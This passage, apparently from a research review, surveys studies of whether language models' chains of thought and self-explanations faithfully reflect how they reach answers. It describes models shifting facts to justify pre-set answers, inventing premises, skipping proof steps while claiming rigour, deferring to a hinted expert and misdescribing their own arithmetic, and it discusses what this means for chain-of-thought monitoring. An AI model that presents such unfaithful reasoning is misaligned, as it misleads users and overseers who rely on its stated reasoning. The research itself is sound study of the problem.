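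Cox and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to edit the statements leading up to the conclusion and to leave out the concluding step. The experiment therefore mainly tested premises, some of which were conclusions of earlier steps. They did not make a matching set of edits to the concluding inference, so their results do not show which kind of edit has more effect.

Both kinds of edit also put the model in the unusual position of continuing from a mistake it did not make. If it can reach the right answer without the edited text, it either gives that answer and contradicts the text, or follows the text and is wrong. Most users would prefer the right answer, although giving it makes the chain less faithful.

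### Premises that change to suit the answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used no hints or edited chains. They asked models to compare two things, such as whether one film came out later than another, and then asked again with the two in the opposite order. If a model gives the same answer each time, the two answers cannot both be right. To support such a pair of answers, models would state different release dates for the same film, so the premise appears to have depended on the answer.

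Such a case could be a fluke, so Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs of questions and set three conditions for calling a pair unfaithful:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all the questions of that type, its answers lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points.
- The question it does worse on is the one whose correct answer goes against that leaning.

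By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about three quarters of the unfaithful pairs still counted as unfaithful.

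In the most common pattern, as with the films, a model changes a fact between the two questions. In the typical model, this alone accounted for about half of the unfaithful pairs. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it should have said "yes", but it said "no" in 126 of 200 answers. In one chain, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

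The model could have applied the same inference rule to both questions even though its argument changed. The statement about continents is a general claim about geography, so it is a false conditional premise rather than an inference rule. A rarer pattern does involve the inference, because the model repeats the same reasoning for both questions but fails to reverse its final "yes" or "no".

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the models might not have settled on an answer before stating the premises. Changing the order of the words could affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts could then produce the answer. But they point out that the changed facts repeatedly favour the same answer, and that a probe could partly detect the model's leaning towards an answer before the reasoning began. Differences in recall also cannot easily explain the cases in which only the argument changed.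 These are good reasons to suspect post hoc reasoning, but comparing answers does not show whether the premises or the answer came first in any particular chain.

In a second experiment, the same researchers looked for bad inferences behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem is to find the positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. To rule out every larger n, it tried one set of values for a, b and c with n = 2, found that they did not satisfy the equation, and wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints. The conclusion is true but does not follow from a single failed example, and the model's stated reasoning contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the model this step in a new conversation, it identified the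 step as invalid.

The answer may have come from memory, a guess or reasoning inside the network. In each case, the reader would see a step presented as if it had established the answer when it had not. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developers.

### Reading the answer before the chain begins

To see whether a model has an answer before it starts reasoning, Cox and colleagues examined its activations just before the chain. Their prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at the final colon. For each task, they used 500 questions to build a probe and another 500 to test it. The probe is a direction calculated in the same way as Bertolazzi and colleagues' validity direction, but with the questions grouped by the answer the model eventually gave:

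w = mean("yes") − mean("no")

For each new question, the probe's score is the cosine similarity between its activations x and the direction w:

s = cos(x, w)

A high score predicts "yes". The researchers measured prediction quality by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. A probe that only guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models and the average gain in accuracy from writing a chain, calculated from the published results.

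| Task | Gain from writing a chain | AUC before the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 |

On anachronisms and social acceptability, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning. Cox and colleagues conclude that answers are easier to predict in advance on tasks that benefit less from a chain of thought. The two tasks that gained almost nothing from a chain fit this conclusion well. However, sports questions gained nearly as much as logical deduction did, and their answers were much easier to predict than those for logical deduction.

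The pattern also does not hold across models within logical deduction. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from writing a chain (24 points), but its answers were the easiest to predict (0.88). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict (0.69), possibly because they were erratic. An unpredictable answer is therefore not good evidence that the model worked it out in the chain.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of w to its activations as it wrote, in the direction of the wrong answer:

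x′ = x + αw

They increased the strength α in steps up to 20. For comparison, they steered in random directions of the same length at right angles to w. Steering in the probe direction reversed more than half of the answers, and it was more effective than steering in the random directions for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, because random directions had little effect on them. In the smaller models, strong random steering reversed up to about half the answers, which is what would happen if the steering damaged the models so much that they were guessing.

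The comparison shows that the direction is related to the answer. It is weaker evidence that the answer was already determined before the reasoning began, because the researchers steered at every word after the prompt, including those in the final answer. Steering only at the colon would have tested more directly whether the model's state before the reasoning determines the answer.

### Invented premises and non sequiturs

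Steering a model towards a wrong answer also shows what kind of reasoning it writes to get there. Cox and colleagues classified the chains of reasoning by whether all the premises are true and whether the conclusion would follow if they were. GPT-5-mini judged each chain after being given the correct answer. The table shows the results for a random sample of 200 chains that ended in a wrong answer after steering.

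| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | Sound reasoning: 5 (2.5%) | Non sequitur: 40 (20%) |
| **At least one premise false** | Invented premise: 47 (23.5%) | Both faults: 108 (54%) |

Sound reasoning cannot lead to a wrong answer, so GPT-5-mini mislabeled the five chains in that cell. When it judged the same 200 chains again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label. Most of the changes were between a single fault and both faults. The sample covers all strengths of steering, and both faults became more common with stronger steering, so gentler steering would produce a different mix.

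A chain of thought about a fruit stand illustrates the non sequitur. Gemma 2 2B was told that limes are the cheapest fruit and asked whether that was plausible. Under steering, it repeated that limes are the cheapest and then answered that the statement is implausible. Its premises are correct, so a reader can find the error by checking the last step.

An invented premise is harder to notice because a reader who accepts it will find nothing wrong with the rest of the argument. For example, when asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a steered Qwen model wrote that this is another name for whistleblowing, which people generally admire, and concluded that it is appropriate.

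The two faults are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. One question states that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The steered model wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada came first. GPT-5-mini labelled the chain as having an invented premise because the last step relies on a false statement. But the steered model derived that statement from a correct premise by a bad inference. A classifier that only assigns a label to the whole chain cannot distinguish this error from an invented premise. The links between steps described earlier would show that the model inferred the false statement before using it as a premise.

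One of the two other explanations Cox and colleagues consider for the reversed answers is that the steering might have damaged the models' reasoning in general. They argue against this because steering in random directions had less effect, and because a damaged model would be unlikely to write a coherent argument with a false premise chosen to support the new answer. Their argument is persuasive for the chains with invented premises, but those make up less than a quarter of the sample. More than half had both faults, and some of those were gibberish, so damage probably explains a good part of the results.

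The steering might also have changed the text of the chain, which then produced the answer as it normally would. Cox and colleagues reply with the non sequiturs, in which the answer changed although the written premises still supported the original one, so those premises cannot explain the new answer. This reply does not cover invented premises. Perhaps the steering made the model write that telling on people is whistleblowing, and this false statement then led to "yes". The same text would result if the answer had already been fixed as "yes" and the model had then generated a premise to support it, so a false premise in a chain may be either a cause or a result of a wrong answer.

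It is also uncertain what the direction represents. Cox and colleagues doubt that a model has a separate feature for the answer to every question. When they translated the direction for anachronisms into words from the model's vocabulary, the top word for Gemma 2 9B was "impossible". They suggest the direction represents a general concept, such as impossibility or implausibility, from which the answer follows in context. If so, the model has classified the sentence before the chain begins, and the chain gives reasons for that classification.

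The effect was much weaker in the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only on the anachronism task, and even there steering changed hardly any more answers than random directions did. They suggest that reasoning models do more of the necessary computation in the chain of thought. This remains a hypothesis because they tested only one reasoning model and one steering method, but the result means that the high rates from small instruction-tuned models should not be applied to reasoning models.

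### Which steps change the outcome

Instead of altering a chain, a researcher can stop it at some point and let the model continue many times from there. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used this method to measure how much each step contributes. They counted how often the new continuations reached the original final answer, first without a given step and then with it. The importance of step a, after the text s, is the difference:

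A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from the text so far, and Q(s, a) is the chance once the model has also written the step. Du and colleagues estimated each chance from 50 continuations. They called a step *consequential* if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. They judged this with a statistical method that pools neighbouring measurements to reduce noise.

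In one chain about a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. It first wrote that it might have misread the problem, and the chance did not change. It later wrote that the coordinates of one point might be wrong and found a wrong sign, which raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. Both remarks sound like routine checking, so a reader would have little reason to expect such different effects.

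Du and colleagues ran most of their experiments on three small Qwen3 models, using school and competition mathematics, with extended reasoning switched off. They also tested the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched on. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 1.8% of the smallest model's steps without extended reasoning and even less with it.

Du and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort the steps by function to find out what the consequential ones do. They took their list of types from earlier work, including *Thought Anchors* by Bogdan and colleagues (2025). The types do not separate premises from inferences, but most have a usual role, shown in the last column.

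| Step type | What the model does | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates or interprets the problem | Premise from the question |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a definition, formula or detail | Premise |
| Computation | Calculates or rearranges an expression | Inference |
| Result consolidation | Combines or summarises results | Inference or restatement |
| Verification | Checks an earlier result | Repeated inference |
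| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, reconsiders or backtracks | May withdraw a premise or conclusion |
| Planning | Chooses how to proceed | Neither |
| Final answer emission | Gives the answer | Conclusion |

In correct solutions without extended reasoning, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were the most likely to be consequential. With extended reasoning, the most likely were steps that computed something or expressed doubt. In incorrect solutions, with or without extended reasoning, the step that gave the final answer was the most likely to be consequential. Du and colleagues infer that the model without extended reasoning often made up its wrong answer at the end. If so, a reader could learn little from the earlier premises and steps about where the error came from.

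The measure compares a step with what the model would probably have written anyway, so premises may often matter even though restating the problem and recalling facts are not at the top of these lists. If almost every continuation of Omar's chain would include "The holder's children under 21 qualify", writing it hardly changes the chance of the final answer. Its importance is then close to zero, though the answer may depend on it completely. Du and colleagues make the same point about a logical expression, where a step can be necessary for the answer but have no measured importance because the model reliably produces it.

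Bogdan and colleagues proposed a measure that comes closer to testing whether a premise is necessary. It compares continuations after the original step with continuations after a step with a different meaning. In the Omar example, this would mean finding continuations in which the model gave a different age limit. Du and colleagues note that a confident model almost never writes a different step, so there may be too few such continuations to compare.

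Resampling also shows how a hint affects the rest of the reasoning. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with extended reasoning on, 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the chains had at least one consequential step. When the question mentioned an expert who thought the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% of the chains had one, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. In most of these chains, even a step that mentioned the expert made no difference to the answer, because the question had already determined it. A standard hint test would have counted such a chain as faithful because it mentioned the expert.

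Finally, Du and colleagues tested whether language models can identify the consequential steps by reading the chain. They scored these judges by average precision, which is high when the steps ranked as most important are the consequential ones. Random guessing scores about 0.02, and a near-perfect judge scores only about 0.6 because the resampling is noisy. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the main test set. Judges trained on thousands of measured steps reached about 0.3 on chains with wrong answers but at most 0.10 on chains with correct ones. Larger judges might do better, although the trained ones improved little with size. For now, a step's tone and its place in the argument do not reliably indicate how much it changed the outcome.

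### Whether necessary reasoning is more faithful

Much of the evidence against written reasoning comes from questions that a model can answer without it. The Anthropic researchers concluded that monitoring chains is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably, at least in tasks that do not require a chain. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, suggests treating a chain less as a report on the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad that helps the model with tasks that need planning or memory. If the model cannot solve a problem without a scratchpad, it has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can then see. Du and colleagues cite supporting work by Emmons and colleagues (2025) indicating that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

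Several of the results above are consistent with this argument. Answers to logical deduction questions were harder to predict before the chain than answers to easier questions. Steering had almost no effect on the reasoning model. In Du and colleagues' experiments, nearly every solution to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, contained at least one consequential step, but far fewer solutions to simple school problems did.

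Du and colleagues found that, with extended reasoning switched on, the share of solutions in which the model was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Each continuation in their test included a complete new chain of reasoning, so the result shows that the model reliably finds the answer when it can reason at length. It does not establish whether the model could do so without writing anything, although Du and colleagues take it to mean that the model has effectively solved these problems before it begins.

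The argument from necessity is strongest for intermediate results. If a model has to add up twelve medical bills and cannot do so in one pass through the network, it probably used the running totals in its chain. If so, changing a total should change the answer, which can be tested. Necessary reasoning can still have gaps. The shortcuts in the Putnam solutions occurred on hard problems, where a model might use some written steps and skip the part it could not prove.

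Premises are easier to leave out of the chain than calculations. The model can read the question at every step and draw on background knowledge stored in the network, so it can use information from either without stating it in the chain. A hint such as Omar's remark about Leo can therefore influence a long calculation without appearing in it. The list of premises would then be incomplete, even though the model needed the calculation to reach the answer.

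The argument does little to answer Omar's question, because a model can apply one age limit to one person without writing anything. He could check by asking for only "yes" or "no" in a new conversation. If the answer is correct, the model can produce it without the four lines. He would learn more by changing the limit in the policy text to 18 and asking again, since a model that uses the policy should then answer that Maya does not qualify.

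The argument is weakest for inference rules. A model that cannot track a running total internally has to write it down, but it does not have to write down modus ponens to use it. As Carroll's story illustrates, the model has to apply the rule whether or not it names it. A chain of thought may therefore name a rule that the model did not use, even when the model needed the chain to reach its answer.

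## Whether the rule a model states is the rule it uses

A model can state every premise correctly and still misdescribe what it did with them. The clearest known example is two-digit addition, where the premises are the two numbers and researchers have partly traced how one model adds them. Most research on this problem is about methods of calculation and rules for sorting inputs, rather than rules of logic such as modus ponens. A sorting rule such as "an input is True if it contains the word 'lizard'" is strictly speaking a conditional premise, but a model that gives it as the basis for its answers is also describing the general procedure it follows, possibly wrongly.

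### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a copy of the network in which *features* replace some of the original parts. Each feature responds to something a person can usually recognise, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then traced which features activated which others on the way to an answer. For 36 + 59, they found two routes running in parallel:

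- *Rough size:* features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- *Last digit:* features for a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

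The researchers also asked Haiku for the sum in a conversation, requesting a one-word answer, and it answered "95". When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is a valid method taught in schools, and part of the description is accurate, since the last-digit route does look up 6 + 9. But in the routes the researchers traced, the tens digit comes from the rough size of the sum, not from a carried 1. They found the same features when they traced the "95" in the conversation, so asking in a conversation had not made Haiku switch to carrying.

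Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, through whatever internal changes made its answers more accurate.

Haiku used its own method consistently. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So a model can apply one rule across very different subjects and still describe another rule when asked.

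Lindsey and colleagues write that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of the computation. Haiku might also calculate a carry somewhere they did not see. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes to read carries from the activations of another model, LLaMA3-8B, but that model may not use them. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examined a model that finds a given digit of a number written in a given base. The model represented the intermediate quantities a textbook method would need, but the route the researchers traced to its answer did not include them.

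Other models seem to add in ways that nobody teaches. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that they add by rotating these points like the hands of a clock. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues showing that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months and hours. If these findings are right, "I carried the 1" would misdescribe how these models add, too.

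### Asking a model to state its rule

Tracing is slow, so most researchers compare a model's stated rule with its behaviour. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built a dataset from 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains a digit" or "starts with the word 'lizard'". Each input is a string of five words or numbers, labelled True or False. The test has three stages:

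1. The model sees labelled examples and classifies new inputs of the same kind.
2. It classifies inputs altered to catch it out. If the rule is "contains the word 'receive'", for example, an input might contain "recieve".
3. It states the rule, either in its own words or by choosing between two options.

The second stage matters because several rules can fit ordinary examples equally well. For example, nobody can tell whether a model's rule for "dog" ignores capital letters until the model has classified an input containing "DOG". When a model stated an unexpected rule, the researchers counted it as correct if it predicted the model's behaviour on both ordinary and altered inputs.

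Most of this work dates from mid-2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On the three rules each model applied best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly in its own words 72% of the time and GPT-3 7% of the time. Given two options, GPT-4 always chose correctly, but GPT-3 did no better than chance. After further training, GPT-3 classified more than 90% of both ordinary and altered inputs correctly for ten rules, but in 200 attempts it never stated the rule it was following. After more training on correct explanations, it still never did so for seven of the ten.

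GPT-3's failure shows that a model can follow a simple rule reliably without being able to state it. GPT-4's success is harder to interpret because the labelled examples were still in the prompt when it stated the rule. It could have inferred a rule from those examples without any information about how it had classified the inputs.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by removing the examples. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each choosing between two flats, two loans or two of something else. Every option had five attributes, such as a flat's size and ceiling height, and each person chose the option with the higher score:

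score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes and w₁ to w₅ are the weights the person gives them. The researchers picked the weights at random between −100 and 100 and never showed them to the models in this training. They then had the models make new choices, used those choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and asked the models for the weights in separate conversations.

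The weights the models reported correlated at 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights they used. The same models without this training reported weights with almost no correlation (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats cannot explain the result. After the models practised reporting the weights of some of the imaginary people, the correlations for the others rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The reports therefore contain real information about a learned rule, but a correlation of 0.54 means they account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

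A set of weights summarises a model's choices, but many different computations could produce the same choices. Plunkett and colleagues did not trace the computation, so their result does not conflict with the addition case. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) treats describing outputs and describing internal mechanisms as separate abilities, and investigates whether training can teach a model both.

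A model's success at describing one learned behaviour may also be weak evidence that it can describe others. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) got models to describe their own behaviour accurately with very little added training. Adding a single direction to the activations reproduced nearly all of the training's effect. But the directions for different tasks were independent, and the models' ability to describe themselves did not extend to every area.

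### Right answers without the right rule

In an inductive task, a model has to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new case. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) generated rules for changing lists of numbers. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. After seeing five examples, the models had to state the rule in one task and give the result for a new list in another. The table shows how often they succeeded with lists of three numbers.

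| Model | Correct rule | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 | 44% | 79% |

The gap appeared in nearly every version of the task, although with lists of eight numbers GPT-4 was slightly better at stating the rule than at getting the correct result (46% against 42%). The models also usually needed fewer examples to get their first correct result than to state their first correct rule.

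Li and colleagues argue that the models often rely on similar examples instead of a rule. Someone who has seen that [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7] can make a good guess about [3, 4, 7]. With lists of five numbers, GPT-4o was right 66% of the time when the examples were random, 84% when every number in the examples was within 1 of its counterpart in the new list, and 49% when none was. A model that had worked out the rule should depend much less on how close the examples are.

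The gap in the table is weaker evidence, because a rule that fails on some lists will sometimes give the right result on the one tested. But when GPT-4o had to write a rule first and then apply it, its correct results fell from 76% to 56%, even though it stated the correct rule as often as before (46%). This supports the argument, because its direct answers must often have come from something better than the rules it could write down.

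*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes a similar effect in GPT-4. The model had to learn which objects an invented adjective such as "wudsy" describes, for example those that are blue or small. At each stage it saw the correct labels for the earlier objects, stated a rule, and labelled a new set. The researchers turned each stated rule into a short program and compared the program's labels with the model's.

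For rules that need only "and", "or" and "not", the labels agreed 96.3% of the time, but only 44.1% of the model's final rules were correct. For instance, when the true rule was "blue or small", the model's final rule was "small triangle or rectangle", which fits 70% of the labelled objects. For harder rules, such as "the same colour as another object", the labels agreed 95.5% of the time in the sample checked, but none of the final rules was correct.

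GPT-4 usually followed the rule it stated, even when that rule was wrong. The researchers infer that the rule and the labels come from a common representation. A simpler explanation is that the model wrote the rule first and then read it while labelling. Towards the end of the simpler tasks, its accuracy was 98.7% when it wasn't asked for a rule and 93.4% when it was. Asking for the rule may have led the model to use a less accurate method.

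Grid puzzles raise a further question: whether the stated rule is the one the puzzle's designer had in mind. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three reasoning models 480 puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The model has to state the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups:

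- *correct and intended:* the rule fits the examples and uses the designer's idea
- *correct but unintended:* the rule fits the examples in some other way
- *incorrect:* the rule does not fit the examples

In one puzzle, the solver must pick the colour in the middle. The models received each colour as a number, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rule that finds the rarest numbers, sorts them and takes the second. The rule fits the examples by coincidence and also gave the right answer. When the models received the grids as text and could run Python code, about 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 19% of Claude's. For people, who saw the puzzles as pictures, the figure was about 7%, although another 19% of their rules could not be classified.

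These cases do not show that the models misreported their rules. Claude may really have sorted the numbers. In more than 90% of the puzzles, the model's grid fitted the rule it stated, whether or not the grid was correct. That agreement is most informative when the stated rule leads to a wrong grid and the model produces that grid. When the intended rule and an unintended one both lead to the correct grid, the grid does not show which rule the model used.

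More test cases help to tell such rules apart. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the models they tested, all with downloadable weights, got 63.5% of the grids right on average. But each model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles, so one correct grid is poor evidence that a model has found a rule that works in general. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models could succeed without being able to state the rule, apparently by copying an item from the examples.

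### Right rules that the model does not apply

A model can also state the right rule and then give the wrong answer. When Beger and colleagues showed the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of puzzles but produced the correct grid in only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Much of this gap comes from misreading the image. The researchers found errors such as a miscounted row or a misplaced object in 49% to 77% of the puzzles, depending on the model. A model that misreads the grid starts from a false premise, so it may have used the rule it stated and still given the wrong answer.

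*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) reports a clearer mismatch. The researchers gave models images with competing answers, such as one object at the top and another at the bottom. In the examples, the correct answer always followed the same cue, such as being at the top. Gemma-4-12B named the top-or-bottom rule in most of its explanations, but it answered with the bottom object even when the examples called for the top one. Because the model could name the relevant difference, it probably worked out the rule from the examples but answered by a different one, rather than misreading them.

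### How to test a stated rule

To find out whether a model uses the rule it states, a researcher needs inputs for which that rule and its rivals give different answers. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model for its rule and write it precisely enough that a person or program can apply it.
2. List other rules that fit the answers seen so far, including shortcuts such as copying a similar example.
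3. Choose new inputs on which the rules disagree, and write down what each rule predicts.
4. Give the model these inputs in new conversations, without the stated rule, and compare its answers with the predictions.

Suppose a model has seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] and states that the first two numbers both become the sum of the second and third. Adding the first and third numbers would fit the example equally well, and so would adding 7 to the second. The answers in the last column are made up.

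| Input | Stated rule: second + third | Rival: first + third | Rival: second + 7 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 3, 7] | [10, 10, 7] | [10, 10, 7] | [10, 10, 7] | [10, 10, 7] |
| [3, 4, 7] | [11, 11, 7] | [10, 10, 7] | [11, 11, 7] | [11, 11, 7] |
| [5, 2, 6] | [8, 8, 6] | [11, 11, 6] | [9, 9, 6] | [9, 9, 6] |
| [1, 8, 2] | [10, 10, 2] | [3, 3, 2] | [15, 15, 2] | [15, 15, 2] |

The first row doesn't help tell the rules apart. The second row is evidence against the rule of adding the first and third numbers, but it still fits the stated rule. The last two rows fit only the rule of adding 7, so the model has probably misstated its rule. Two answers that exactly match the same other rule are unlikely to be arithmetic slips, though one might be.

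*When Context Misleads* (2026) uses the same design to test whether a model applies a rule from misleading examples to a question about the real world. Two answers to each question are recorded in advance, one that follows the misleading rule and one that fits the real world. The main score is the share of real-world answers among those that match either rule, so unrelated mistakes don't count as evidence for either one. The same approach works for rules of conduct. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) sorts the safety policies that models state into types, such as refusing every request of some kind or refusing with exceptions. A model that follows a policy without exceptions will refuse however a user words the request.

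Passing the test rules out only the alternative rules that someone thought of. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model that seems to look for the word "lizard" could be looking for either "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk". Ordinary inputs would not reveal which. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to predict the model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges self-explanations by whether they help to predict a model's behaviour, and reports that they do.

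The test cannot separate two procedures that always give the same answer. Carrying and Haiku's two routes both give 95 for 36 + 59, and they agree on every other sum the model gets right. Mistakes can sometimes help tell procedures apart. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) compares the accuracy of three models on long additions with a formula that assumes a model uses the same method at every length. Gemini Pro's accuracy did not fit the formula, possibly because the model changed methods as the numbers got longer. It did fit when the prompt made the model split the numbers into digits and write out each step. This evidence is indirect, and identifying the method would still require looking inside the network.

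### Rules stated before and after the answer

Much of this evidence comes from descriptions requested after the answer, which are not the chain of thought that led to it. Haiku answered in one word, so it had no written chain of thought that could be unfaithful. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it could have used the written carry to work out the tens digit. The addition case therefore shows that a model can describe a method it did not use, but not that written working is equally unreliable.

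The objection applies equally to the results of Sherburn and colleagues and Plunkett and colleagues, who collected descriptions separately from the answers. It also applies to Gemma's failure to use the rule it named. These experiments test whether a model can report on its own behaviour, and users rely on that ability when they ask "How did you get that?"

In the grid puzzles, the prompt asked for the rule before the grid, so the model had the rule in its context while writing the grid. But both came after the chain of thought, which Beger and colleagues did not analyse. The stated rule might summarise the chain accurately or leave out how the model found the solution.

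The results from GPT-4 on "wudsy" objects and GPT-4o on lists of numbers are the most credible, because the model wrote its rule before answering. They suggest that a rule written first influences the answer, but that asking for one can also change how the model reaches its answer. Someone who wants to know how a model normally answers should therefore collect its answers first, without asking for a rule, and then check whether the rule it states later predicts them.

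## Whether rules and facts are handled separately inside the network

To learn whether a model keeps premises and inference rules apart while it computes, researchers trace how information moves through the network, because the model's answers alone cannot show this. They usually use short logic problems written with letters.

A language model processes text as a series of *tokens*, which in these problems are mostly single letters and words. For each token, it maintains a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. *Attention heads* in each layer copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head divides its attention among the earlier tokens and copies most from those with the largest share. Other parts of the layer, called MLPs, work on one token at a time. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two slightly different prompts,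 copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measure how far the second run's answer moves towards the first run's answer.

### Four groups of attention heads

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, traced how three open models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, solve problems such as this one:

- *Rules:* "A or B implies C" and "D implies E".
- *Facts:* A is true, B is false and D is true.
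- *Question:* whether C is true.

The prompt includes a few solved examples, so the model answers with a minimal proof, in this case "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." The researchers examined the network just before the model wrote the first "A". By then, the model must have found the rule about C, compared the facts about A and B, and chosen A, since one true alternative is enough to satisfy an "or".

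They found the same four groups of heads in all three models. The table describes one head from each group in Gemma-2-9B, which got about 83% of the "or" proofs right. The percentages are average shares of the head's attention within the problem.

| Group | Layer | Where the head's attention goes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19 | From the "C" in the question to the "C" in "A or B implies C" (over 85%) |
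| Rule-moving | 23 | From the end of the prompt to the "C" in the question (about 50%) |
| Fact-processing | 26 | From the end of the prompt to the sentence "A is true" (about 60%) |
| Decision | 30 | From the end of the prompt to the letter "A" (about 80%) |

The rule-locating head collects information about the relevant rule at the question's "C". The rule-moving head carries this information to the end of the prompt, where the other two groups use it to find the right fact and choose the first word.

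Hong and colleagues identified these heads by changing the question from C to E, so that the proof should start with "D" instead of "A". Patching showed that only a few heads had much influence on this change, and the MLPs had little. The researchers then made a narrower change by swapping the order of the two rules, which alters where a head must attend but not the answer. Patching in activations from the swapped version disrupted the rule-locating heads most. Another narrow change, swapping the truth values of the facts, had its largest effect through the fact-processing heads. This is good evidence that the model retrieves rules and facts by different routes.

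To test whether the heads are also sufficient, the researchers asked about C but froze every other attention head at its activations from the question about E. With 13 heads running normally, the model kept 94% of its usual preference for the correct first word. On this scale, −100% is a preference for the wrong word as strong as the usual preference for the correct one. The figure fell to −97% without the rule-locating heads, −40% without the rule-moving heads, 17% without the fact-processing heads and −111% without the decision heads, so all four groups are necessary.

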